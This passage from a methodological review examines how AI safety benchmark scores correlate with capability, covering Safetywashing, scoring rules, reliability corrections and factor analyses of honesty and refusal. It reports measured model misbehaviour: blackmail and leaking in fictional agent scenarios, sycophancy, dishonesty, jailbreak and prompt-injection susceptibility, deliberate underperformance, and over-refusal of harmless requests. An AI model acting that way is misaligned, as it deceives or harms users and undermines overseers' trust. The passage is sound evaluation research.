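These correlations also depend on the kind of capability tested. In the conference paper, the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA correlated 0.86 with a score built from knowledge tests but 0.61 with one built from mathematics tests. Correlations with resistance to sycophancy varied less, from −0.58 for common sense to −0.69 for knowledge.

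### What *Safetywashing* found

The preprint covers 26 chat models from eight developers, with 0.5 to 180 billion parameters. All date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Ren and colleagues built the capability score from twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models.

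The table shows the correlations between selected safety tests and the capability score. The intervals use Fisher's transformation and assume the 26 models are independent.

| Safety score (higher is safer) | What the model has to do | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judge everyday moral questions | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Choose the truth over a common misconception | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
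| MT-Bench | Give answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answer correctly when the text settles the matter | 0.77 | 0.54 to 0.89 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treat groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | −0.06 to 0.64 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoid favouring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 | −0.12 to 0.61 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests despite a trick prompt | −0.31 | −0.63 to 0.08 |
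| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoid guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 | −0.66 to 0.02 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoid harming others in text adventures | −0.50 | −0.74 to −0.14 |
| Sycophancy | Give an answer other than the one the user prefers | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.38 |
| WMDP | Lack knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.89 | −0.95 to −0.76 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capability. They compared each safety benchmark's correlation with the twelve-test capability score to the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, which was 0.675. A correlation with a twelve-test score is normally higher than one with a single test, so a fairer comparison is the average correlation between each capability benchmark and the capability score. That average is 0.83, slightly inflated because each benchmark is part of the score. By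 this standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are about as closely tied to general ability as a typical capability benchmark.

They also correlated the safety scores with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models. The scores most strongly correlated with capability had similar correlations with compute, such as 0.80 for MT-Bench and −0.91 for the biology part of WMDP. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated less strongly with compute (−0.09 to −0.23 for three kinds of attack) than with capability (−0.28 to −0.43).

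The results suggest that knowledge and propensity relate differently to capability. More capable models know more about what is ethical but are less likely to resist a user's preferred answer. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction but warn against using it to predict the result for a new test. The MASK results described earlier fit the pattern, since honesty had a correlation of −0.60 with compute (95% interval −0.80 to −0.28) while accuracy rose.

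### A sign that changes between versions

The MACHIAVELLI result shows that the direction in which a score is coded can easily cause problems. The correlation with capability is −0.50 in the preprint but +0.48 for 22 of the same models in the conference paper, even though both versions define a positive correlation as meaning that more capable models are safer. The conference paper concludes that power-seeking decreases as models become more capable.

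The four extra models cannot explain the change. Even in the worst case, adding them to the other 22 would lower a rank correlation of 0.48 only to about −0.10. The two versions also use slightly different capability benchmarks, but this should barely change how the models rank. MACHIAVELLI's two other measures also change sign but stay nearly the same size, going from +0.46 to −0.46 and from +0.55 to −0.53. The most likely explanation is that one version has the scores reversed, but it is unclear which one.

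The correlation for ambiguous BBQ questions changes from +0.29 to −0.37, also a larger change than four models could cause. The MACHIAVELLI and ambiguous BBQ rows of the table are therefore less reliable than their intervals suggest. An analyst can guard against such errors by reading some transcripts from the model with the lowest safety score to check that it really behaves badly.

### How the scoring rule can decide the answer

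Calibration is the clearest example of two scoring rules giving opposite answers. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $a_c$ is the share of right answers among those given with confidence $c$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\left[(a_c - c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\left[a_c(1-a_c)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

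Suppose one model always assigns its answers 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better). The whole difference comes from the refinement term, which shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

Ren and colleagues found that, in their chat models, the Brier score on MMLU correlated 0.96 with accuracy, while the square root of the calibration error correlated only 0.20. Both measures were oriented so that higher is better. In image classifiers, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.15. These correlations are with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capability score, so they are not directly comparable with the table above.

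The 0.20 correlation may underestimate how closely calibration error is related to accuracy. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the two correlated at 0.48, above the 0.40 that Ren and colleagues treat as the limit for a low correlation. After a standard adjustment that rescales all of a model's confidence levels by one number, the PIQA correlation was −0.07. With 26 models, much of this variation could be chance.

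TruthfulQA, a more common measure of honesty, is just as sensitive to scoring. Accuracy at choosing the true answer from a list correlated 0.81 with capability. When chat models wrote their own answers, truthfulness correlated only 0.33. The correlation rose to 0.73 when answers also had to be informative, which takes knowledge. An analyst using the same questions and models could therefore report that truthfulness loads strongly or weakly on general ability.

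The agent-safety audit found the same problem in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read 571 records of an agent's actions and judge whether each is unsafe. Wang and colleagues scored 20 models in four ways and correlated each score with MMLU.

| R-Judge score | What earns marks | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the official score | Catching unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 |
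| Balanced accuracy | Average success on unsafe and harmless records | 0.71 |
| Recall | Catching unsafe records | 0.40 |
| Specificity | Passing harmless records | 0.16 |

A model can get high specificity just by being lenient, since one that calls every record harmless scores 100%. Balanced accuracy gives that model 50%, the same as a coin toss, so it measures skill at telling harmless records from the rest. Mistral Nemo had higher specificity than GPT-4.1 (0.80 against 0.61) but lower balanced accuracy (0.63 against 0.76). The weak correlation therefore probably reflects differences in leniency, while skill rises with capability.

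The official score has a different weakness. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable answers.

Safety benchmarks can also count failures as good behaviour. AgentHarm's safety score is 1 minus the share of each harmful task that the agent completes, so an agent that attempts a task but completes none of it scores the same as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the audit, had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models compared. This kind of scoring lowers the correlation between safety and capability scores, even if weak and strong models are equally likely to attempt harmful tasks.

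InjecAgent tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in the data they read, and its scores depend on how unusable answers are counted. Only 116 of Llama 3.1 8B's 300 answers were usable. The model resisted 32% of attacks if only usable answers count, 12% if every unusable answer counts as a successful attack, and 74% if every unusable answer counts as safe. More capable models tended to give more usable answers (a correlation of 0.55), so the choice of rule can shift the loading on general ability in either direction. Analysts should report the results under all three rules.

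### How much could be chance

With $n$ models and a correlation of $r$, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For MACHIAVELLI's correlation of −0.50 across 26 models, the transformed value is −0.549 and the margin is 0.409, so the interval is −0.74 to −0.14, as in the table. Rank correlations need a slightly wider interval, and so do samples with related models, such as the eight here from the Qwen 1.5 series. If half the variance in both scores lay between developers, the 26 models would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and the interval would be about −0.79 to −0.03.

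With so few models, an analyst also cannot show that a correlation is low. Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 is below Ren and colleagues' limit of 0.40, but its interval reaches 0.64. If a safety score's true correlation with capability were 0.20, an analyst would need about 160 independent models for an 80% chance of showing that the correlation is below 0.40.

Wang and colleagues found that correlations from small samples of models can mislead. Among their first seven models, AgentHarm scores and R-Judge specificity had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between specificity and MMLU also fell, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16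 with 20.

The larger sample does not rule out a trade-off, though, because the formula above gives an interval of about −0.45 to 0.48 around 0.02 with 18 models.

Range restriction also affects these correlations. Ren and colleagues' sample ranged from tiny models to some of the best open models of 2024. If the standard deviation of capability had been half as large and nothing else had changed, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability would have been about 0.57 instead of 0.81.

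### The same question with newer models

The agent-safety audit comes closest to repeating *Safetywashing* on newer models. It combined MMLU and GPQA into a knowledge score and compared it with three kinds of behaviour. The first test put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The second test used jailbreak prompts, and the third measured success at customer-service tasks.

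| Behaviour | Correlation with knowledge, 2024–25 models | With newer models added |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | not measured |
| Resisting blackmail and leaking | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

Among the original models, those with more knowledge tended to do better work but behave worse in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. The difference between those two correlations remained whichever developer Wang and colleagues excluded. Their estimate of the correlation between knowledge and conduct, −0.44, is much less certain. Its interval runs from −0.85 to 0.09, and the correlation among the 19 added models was 0.07.

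The interval for the change from −0.44 to −0.16 runs from −0.25 to 0.78, so there may have been no change, and the result does not establish that developers have since broken the link between knowledge and misconduct. Wang and colleagues also planned each stage after seeing the previous results, and they treat the whole analysis as exploratory.

Other agent benchmarks give some support to the original pattern. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 such benchmarks, cites preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own initiative.

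### Correcting for unreliability

Noise in either score weakens the correlation between them. To estimate what the correlation would be without noise, an analyst divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_{\text{safety}}\;\rho_{\text{capability}}}}$$

A reliability of 1 means no noise. If an honesty score with a reliability of 0.70 correlates 0.60 with a capability score whose reliability is 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.95), or about 0.74. Capability accounts for 36% of the variance in honesty before correction and 54% after. An unreliable honesty test can therefore make honesty look much more independent of capability than it is.

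The capability score usually needs little correction. When $p$ benchmarks have an average correlation of $\bar r$, their combined score has a reliability of about $p\bar r / (1 + (p-1)\bar r)$. For the twelve benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, this is 0.96.

The usual way to estimate the safety score's reliability is to split the test's questions into two random halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the results. Because each half is shorter than the full test, a correlation of $h$ between the halves implies a reliability of $2h/(1+h)$ for the whole. Wang and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.96 for MMLU and 0.96 to 0.99 for the three main agent-safety benchmarks. Chance in which questions were selected is therefore unlikely to explain why those benchmarks rank models so differently.

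For the test of blackmail and leaking, the reliability estimate comes from the correlation between the two scenarios instead of between random halves. That correlation is only 0.54, which gives a reliability of 0.70. Correcting for this and for MMLU's reliability of 0.96 changes the test's correlation with MMLU from −0.44 to −0.54. But each model's score has a typical standard error of only 4 percentage points, while the scores have a standard deviation of 26 points across models. This implies a much higher reliability of about 0.98, and a corrected correlation of only −0.45.

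Both corrections are valid, and the choice between them depends on what the score is meant to measure. The lower reliability counts the difference between blackmail and leaking as noise, which makes sense for measuring a general tendency to misbehave. If the aim is to describe behaviour in these two scenarios, the higher reliability is appropriate because it counts only random variation in individual decisions as noise. For honesty, the lower reliability is usually more relevant, because a model that is honest in one setting may lie in another.

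The correction makes a correlation larger but no more certain, because it widens the interval by the same factor. The interval of −0.85 to 0.09 becomes −1.04 to 0.11, which extends below −1, the lowest possible correlation. Analysts should therefore report the uncorrected correlation as well. The formula was derived for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for rank correlations. It also assumes that errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the same formatting failures lower both a model's capability score and its honesty score, the correlation may already be too high, and the correction makes that error worse.

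### Checking by developer

Developers train their models differently, so a correlation across all models may mostly show which developers have both strong models and good safety training. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between knowledge and safety for each of the six developers with at least four models.

| Developer | Models | Resisting blackmail and leaking | Resisting jailbreaks |
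|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | 0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | 30 | −0.14 | 0.26 |

Taken at face value, more knowledgeable models behaved better in the blackmail and leaking scenarios if they came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and worse if they came from any other developer. Some of this must be chance, because with only four models, a perfect correlation in one direction or the other turns up one time in twelve when there is no relation. Still, the pooled figure of −0.16 does not describe every developer, so an analyst should not use it to predict how one developer's next model will behave.

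Models with similar knowledge scores can behave very differently. On a scale where 1 means never blackmailing or leaking, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.19, although their knowledge scores were nearly the same. Wang and colleagues removed the part of each safety score that knowledge predicts, then compared the seven developers that had at least three models each. The developer accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in resisting blackmail and leaking, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues caution that their knowledge score omits skills such as planning, so some of this variation may still reflect capability.

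Leaving out one developer at a time doesn't require several models from each developer. In the audit, the correlation between R-Judge's balanced accuracy and MMLU stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 whichever developer was left out. The correlation between R-Judge's specificity and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to 0.39, so even its sign depends on which developer is left out.

### What a high correlation leaves open

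A correlation of 0.81 means that capability accounts for about 66% of the variance in TruthfulQA scores. Some of the other 34% is noise, but some may reflect real differences in truthfulness. The score is therefore a poor way to compare the truthfulness of models that differ in capability, but it can still be useful for comparing two equally capable models, or one model before and after honesty training.

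The correlation also does not show that capability causes the safety score to rise. Readers raised this objection to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post summarising *Safetywashing*. One commenter, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and newer models may also have had more safety training. The correlation would then reflect the history of AI development more than the test itself. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with extra safety training.

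Speaking for himself, adamk agreed that the correlations depend on which models are included and do not show causation. He suggested calculating them only among models trained with similar methods, or even within one family. The eight Qwen 1.5 chat models would suit this, since they belong to one series and their capability scores range from −7.56 to 2.46. Eight models are too few for a precise answer, but if a correlation disappeared among them, that would support shash42's explanation.

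Training can change how a safety score correlates with capability. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated −0.79 with capability among base models and −0.31 among chat models. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −0.20 among base models and 0.40 among chat models. A safety test's loading therefore depends on how the models were trained.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, questioned how much correlations alone can show about the size of an effect. Suppose two safety tests both correlate 0.8 with capability, but the standard deviation of scores across models is 15 points on the first and only 1 point on the second. A model one standard deviation more capable should score 12 points higher on the first test but less than a point higher on the second, and only the first gain would be convincing in a press release. It is therefore worth reporting the spread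 of scores as well as the correlation, as nostalgebraist suggested.

### What a low or negative correlation leaves open

A low correlation with capability does not show that a test measures safety, or even that it measures something other than capability. *Safetywashing* reports that the MATH benchmark correlated only 0.62 with its capability score, less than ETHICS or TruthfulQA did, although MATH was one of the tests used to compute that score. Solving competition mathematics problems is presumably at least as much a matter of capability as avoiding misconceptions is. The correlation may be low because MATH depends more on one particular skill, or because it was so hard for most of these models that it could not separate them well.

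Ceiling effects can also hide a relation between scores. On one of Wang and colleagues' jailbreak prompts, 11 of 22 models refused every request and so tied for the top score. Averaging over three prompts removed the ceiling, and the correlation between refusal and AgentHarm safety, with knowledge held constant, rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

A strongly negative correlation can mean that a safety score is a capability score with the sign reversed. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone make weapons, and it rates a model as safer the fewer questions the model answers correctly. In the conference paper, the safety score from its biology section correlated −0.95 with the knowledge tests, so it measures almost the same thing. WMDP is still useful for checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, but it doesn't measure the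 model's willingness to help an attacker.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly points out that GPT-5 may look less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon, which GPT-2 cannot do. That is a real difference in risk, but not in propensity. To measure propensity, an analyst should count only cases where the model could have done the harmful thing, much as KnownLieBench counts only cases where the model knows the truth.

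A low correlation with capability is more convincing when the score also predicts another test of the same trait. AgentHarm safety scores predict resistance to jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 with knowledge held equal (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97, from 19 models). Some agreement was likely, because both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests and both use AI graders from OpenAI. R-Judge's specificity had no clear relation to resisting jailbreaks (−0.11), which suggests that two scores called "safety" can have little in common.

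## Testing whether safety measures form factors of their own

Honesty can have a single loading only if it is one trait. If two honesty tests rank models differently, each test has its own relation to general ability, and a single loading describes neither. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They found recurring weaknesses in the choice of phenomena, tasks and scoring.

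Psychologists look for convergent evidence, which is agreement between different tests of the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is a lack of strong agreement between tests of different traits. To check for both, they measure several traits, each by several methods, and tabulate all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), the matrix separates true differences in a trait from artefacts of measurement.

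The artefacts arise because a score depends on the method as well as the trait:

$$x = \lambda T + \mu M + e$$

Here $T$ is the trait, $M$ is what scores from the same method have in common (such as one judge's tastes), and $e$ is the remainder. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.7 and $\mu$ is 0.5 for every test, and the traits and methods are all unrelated. Two honesty tests with different judges then correlate at 0.49. An honesty test and a privacy test with the same judge correlate at 0.25, only because they share a judge. A study that uses one judge for everything will therefore find a general factor even if the traits have none.

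### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

The largest analysis of this kind is by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They gave eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 questions in total, to 192 chat models of between 1 billion and about 1 trillion parameters. Item response theory models the answer to each question instead of the total score. The probability that model $m$ gives the answer that question $j$ rewards follows the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks:

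$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's position on whatever the benchmark measures, and $b_j$ and $a_j$ are the question's difficulty and slope. The rewarded answer is often a refusal, so "ability" can just mean readiness to refuse.

The researchers fitted this equation to each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight scores. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid result for every question. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fit badly (RMSEA = 0.32). Two factors explained 69%, but their CFI of 0.88 missed the usual threshold. Three factors explained 77% and met it, with a CFI of 0.97.

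| Factor | Benchmark | What earns marks | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model fine-tuned for the task |
| | AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (negative loading) | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model |
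| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Similarity to reference answers |
| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases |
| | Health-ORSC | Handling health requests safely | Search for set phrases |

Refusal strictness has the best convergent evidence. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlate at 0.89, even though the two benchmarks use different judges. Both correlate between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. The factor measures how often a model refuses, and a model can score high on it without being good at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

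Contextual harm is more doubtful as a separate factor. It correlates 0.65 with refusal strictness, and it is based on two benchmarks that correlate 0.58 with each other. They are the only two of the eight scored by searching for set phrases, so the factor could partly reflect which models use those phrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues keep it separate because its two benchmarks do not share the trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard, but a crude scoring rule could also hide that trade-off.

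### Is the truthfulness factor about truthfulness?

The truthfulness factor also rests on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, the second of which is a refusal test. Their scores correlate at 0.52. If both load equally on a shared factor, each loading is the square root of 0.52, or about 0.72, and the factor accounts for about half the variance in each test.

The two benchmarks have different scoring methods, so a shared judge cannot explain the correlation, but response style might. A model that hedges, declines to commit or disputes the premise of a question could do well on both, whatever it believes. More tests of truthfulness would help settle this, ideally including some that give no credit for declining to answer.

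The correlation of 0.01 between truthfulness and refusal strictness is less convincing evidence that the two factors are distinct than it looks, because the study also found a correlation of −0.56 between TruthfulQA and AHB. If AHB depended only on refusal strictness and TruthfulQA only on truthfulness, their correlation would be the product of their loadings and 0.01, which is practically zero. At least one of the two tests must therefore be related to the other's factor, or the tests must share something that the factors leave out. Strict refusers, as measured by AHB, tend to score worse on TruthfulQA, and the near-zero correlation between the factors doesn't show this.

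General ability seems unlikely to be the whole reason. Among the chat models in *Safetywashing*, capability correlated 0.33 with truthfulness in free-form answers and −0.31 with resistance to human-written jailbreaks. If capability were the only link between truthfulness and jailbreak resistance, they would correlate about −0.10. The figure would be −0.25 for multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which correlated 0.81 with capability. AHB may be more strongly related to capability than the jailbreak test was, though. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do not correlate any of their factors with capability or model size, so their study does not show whether truthfulness is separate from general ability. Capability scores for the same 134 models would be enough to find out.

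The number of factors is also uncertain. Parallel analysis kept three factors with one extraction method and two with principal components. When the researchers fitted a multidimensional model directly to the individual questions, two dimensions gave the best Bayesian information criterion. Adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood for held-out language models by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The researchers conclude that there are at least two dimensions, and describe their factor names as summaries of the loadings, not validated traits. If two factors had to be merged, the most likely pair would be refusal strictness and contextual harm, because they correlate at 0.65.

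### A study that found one factor

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, came to the opposite conclusion. They tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, eight of them related to honesty, in 904 scenarios that often ran over several turns. In one scenario, a user with a money-losing business plan claims experience at a prestigious start-up programme to make the model drop its criticism. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and was the only one that parallel analysis retained.

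Most of the honesty behaviours loaded strongly on this factor, including refusing to deceive (0.955), resisting sycophancy (0.885) and giving truthful information (0.873). Avoiding deliberate underperformance on tests loaded only 0.232, probably because of a ceiling effect.

The results are good convergent evidence for honesty but poor discriminant evidence, because nothing in them distinguishes honesty from good conduct in general. Refusing to deceive correlated most strongly (0.936) with resisting improper requests that escalate gradually, a behaviour outside the honesty category.

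Petrova and Burden's scoring may explain part of the conflict with the eight-benchmark study. They give the top mark only to replies that are both helpful and appropriate, so a model cannot get it by refusing everything. This removes much of the trade-off between strictness and over-refusal that no single factor could fit in the eight-benchmark study.

One model, Claude Opus 4.5, also judged all the behaviours. If its general impression of a model affected every mark, the behaviours would correlate for that reason alone. To explain the whole average correlation of 0.54, that impression would have to account for 54% of the variance in every behaviour. That seems too much, because two judges from other developers gave marks that correlated 0.72 and 0.77 with Claude's on about 450 transcripts, though different judges may share the same biases. A stronger check would be to have one judge score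 half the behaviours and a second judge score the other half, then see whether behaviours from different halves still correlate as strongly.

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that they had fewer models than behaviours, and that developers could have produced the factor by training for many kinds of good conduct at once. Their factor scores correlated 0.72 with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index across 19 models, with an interval of about 0.40 to 0.88. If honesty were related to capability only through this factor, giving truthful information would correlate about 0.63 with capability (0.873 × 0.72). But in MASK, honesty correlated −0.60 with training compute. The two studies used different models and defined honesty differently. Petrova and Burden used a judge's marks for handling a situation well, which are higher for more skilled models, whereas MASK measures whether a model's statements contradict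 its beliefs.

### Do honesty tests agree with one another?

Few studies have given several independent honesty tests to the same models. Some published results can still settle the matter for a particular pair of tests. If two tests correlate $r_1$ and $r_2$ with capability, the correlation between them has to lie within

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

*Safetywashing* reports that capability correlated 0.81 with multiple-choice TruthfulQA and −0.67 with resistance to sycophancy. If both tests were run on the same 26 models, the correlation between them must be between −0.98 and −0.11. These two tests, among the best known in this area, ranked the models of 2024 in partly opposite orders, and an average of the two would have meant very little. They might still agree among equally capable models, so an analyst should also correlate honesty tests after controlling for capability.

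*Lies We Can See* (2026) compared MASK honesty with success at deceiving others in a social deduction game, using 12 models that handle both images and text. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high honesty scores but won about as often as the average model, and the researchers do not claim that MASK predicts success in the game. If both measures reflected a common trait, more honest models should have been worse impostors. But the result is weak evidence against such a trait, because winning takes skill at deception as well as willingness to deceive.

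Tests with the same name can measure different things. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that one sycophancy benchmark varies the timing and strength of a user's objection, another tests whether a model protects the user's self-image, and a third presents user claims that conflict with a picture. The paper also cites a finding that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed measured safety by 5 to 20 percentage points. If question format affects some models more than others, it will lower the correlation between two tests of the same trait that use different formats.

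Training experiments can also test whether safety measures are distinct. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) measured how much computation it took to correct three faults in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The estimates imply that a model ten times larger needs about 11% less computation to correct false answers, three times as much to correct risky stated dispositions and nearly eight times as much to correct sycophancy. The sycophancy estimate is too uncertain to classify, but the gap between the other two suggests that false answers and risky stated dispositions do not reflect a single property.

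### Propensities with an ideal range

The equation for the eight benchmarks assumes that more of a trait always earns more marks, which is wrong for caution and other propensities that a model can have too much of. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore replace the single S-curve with the product of two:

$$P(\text{success}) = A \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta - b_l)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(b_u - \theta)}}$$

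The chance of success is high when the propensity $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The constant $A$ scales the peak to 1. The width of the range depends on the question. A model with a slight preference for red will wrongly choose a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, but only a model with a much stronger preference will choose it over a blue pot with $200.

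To estimate the two limits, a language model rates each question against a written rubric, as in Zhou and colleagues' study of abilities. The researchers measured four propensities in 12 models. The closest to honesty was ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge. They also tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. On benchmarks left out of the training data, adding propensities to abilities raised accuracy by a small but statistically significant 0.019, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

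Romero and colleagues have since extended the approach to 28 propensities, using 8,376 questions. The propensities include risk aversion and Machiavellianism but not honesty or sycophancy. A second language model estimated the limits for each question without seeing the intended ones. It came within one level of both limits on 83% of the questions but matched both exactly on only 31%. They have not yet measured any model's propensities this way, so nobody knows how many factors the 28 would form.

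### What models say about themselves

Measuring a trait with a questionnaire takes far fewer resources. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about tendencies typical of language models, such as needless refusals and disclaimers, and asked 25 models each question 30 times. The answers formed five factors with reliabilities of at least 0.93. The factors reappeared in a separate half of the data, and most questions stayed on the same factor when Contreras left out any one developer's models.

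To see whether the models behaved as they described themselves, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three AI judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a subset of 300.

| Factor | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with AI judges | Human ratings with AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
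| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves matched neither. Guardedness is the most telling example because people rated it more reliably than any other trait, yet the models that called themselves guarded were, if anything, slightly less guarded. The form of the question also mattered, since direct questions and short scenarios about the same tendency produced unrelated rankings of the models (an average correlation of −0.07).

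A neat, reliable and repeatable set of factors can therefore fail to describe behaviour at all. The same is true of behavioural benchmarks, since high reliability shows only that a test measures something consistently.

In the responsiveness row, the questionnaire's correlation was 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. If Contreras had checked the questionnaire against AI judges alone, the result would have looked like good convergent evidence, which is a reason for caution about studies that rely on AI judges. The difference is just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons.

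### A factor across models is not a trait within one

A factor describes how models differ. Suppose model A resists flattery in 60% of its conversations and tells the truth in 60%, while model B does each in 90%. Across the two models, truthfulness and resistance to flattery are perfectly correlated. But within either model, the truth may be no more common in conversations where it resists flattery than in the rest. The correlation across models may exist because model B's developer trained it for both.

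Psychologists face the same problem with people. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) models behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), stable differences between people usually account for only 20% to 40% of the variation in how they express their personality from one moment to the next. If the stable share were 27%, as that study found in its own data, one observation would predict the next poorly, but an average over 100 situations would have a reliability of 0.97. A benchmark with hundreds of questions can therefore rank models very consistently even if each model's behaviour depends largely on the situation.

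Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for stable tendencies within single models. They ran 11 models under 54 combinations of settings, such as different system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation). Each model did the same tasks twice, once after a questionnaire in the same conversation and once in a fresh conversation. They correlated each model's behaviour on the two occasions across the settings. The average correlation was 0.98 for implicit bias, 0.45 for honesty (which they tested through confidence in answers) and −0.02 for sycophancy.

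For three models the sycophancy correlation was about −0.9 or lower, so having the questionnaire in the conversation had reversed the pattern. A correlation near zero, by contrast, could just mean that the settings barely changed a model's behaviour. The link between what models said and what they did also fell from 0.47 in a shared conversation to −0.07 in separate ones for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty.

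Instructions can also change a propensity directly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push each model towards one extreme or the other in seven steps. For most models and propensities, the measured level correlated with the requested level at 0.9 or higher. A score taken without a system prompt therefore measures a default that the company deploying the model can change.

The most direct way to test a trait within a model is to change it and see what else changes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. The share of honest replies on MASK rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. Even within this one benchmark, different kinds of honesty improved by different amounts, with the largest gains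 on questions about known or supplied facts and smaller gains on statistics.

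## Testing whether honesty's loading changes with scale

Honesty could rise with ability among small models and fall with it among large ones. A single correlation across all sizes would combine the two trends and might come out near zero. To check for this, an analyst has to let the relation between honesty and ability vary with scale.

### The interaction model

The simplest model that allows this is a regression with a product term:

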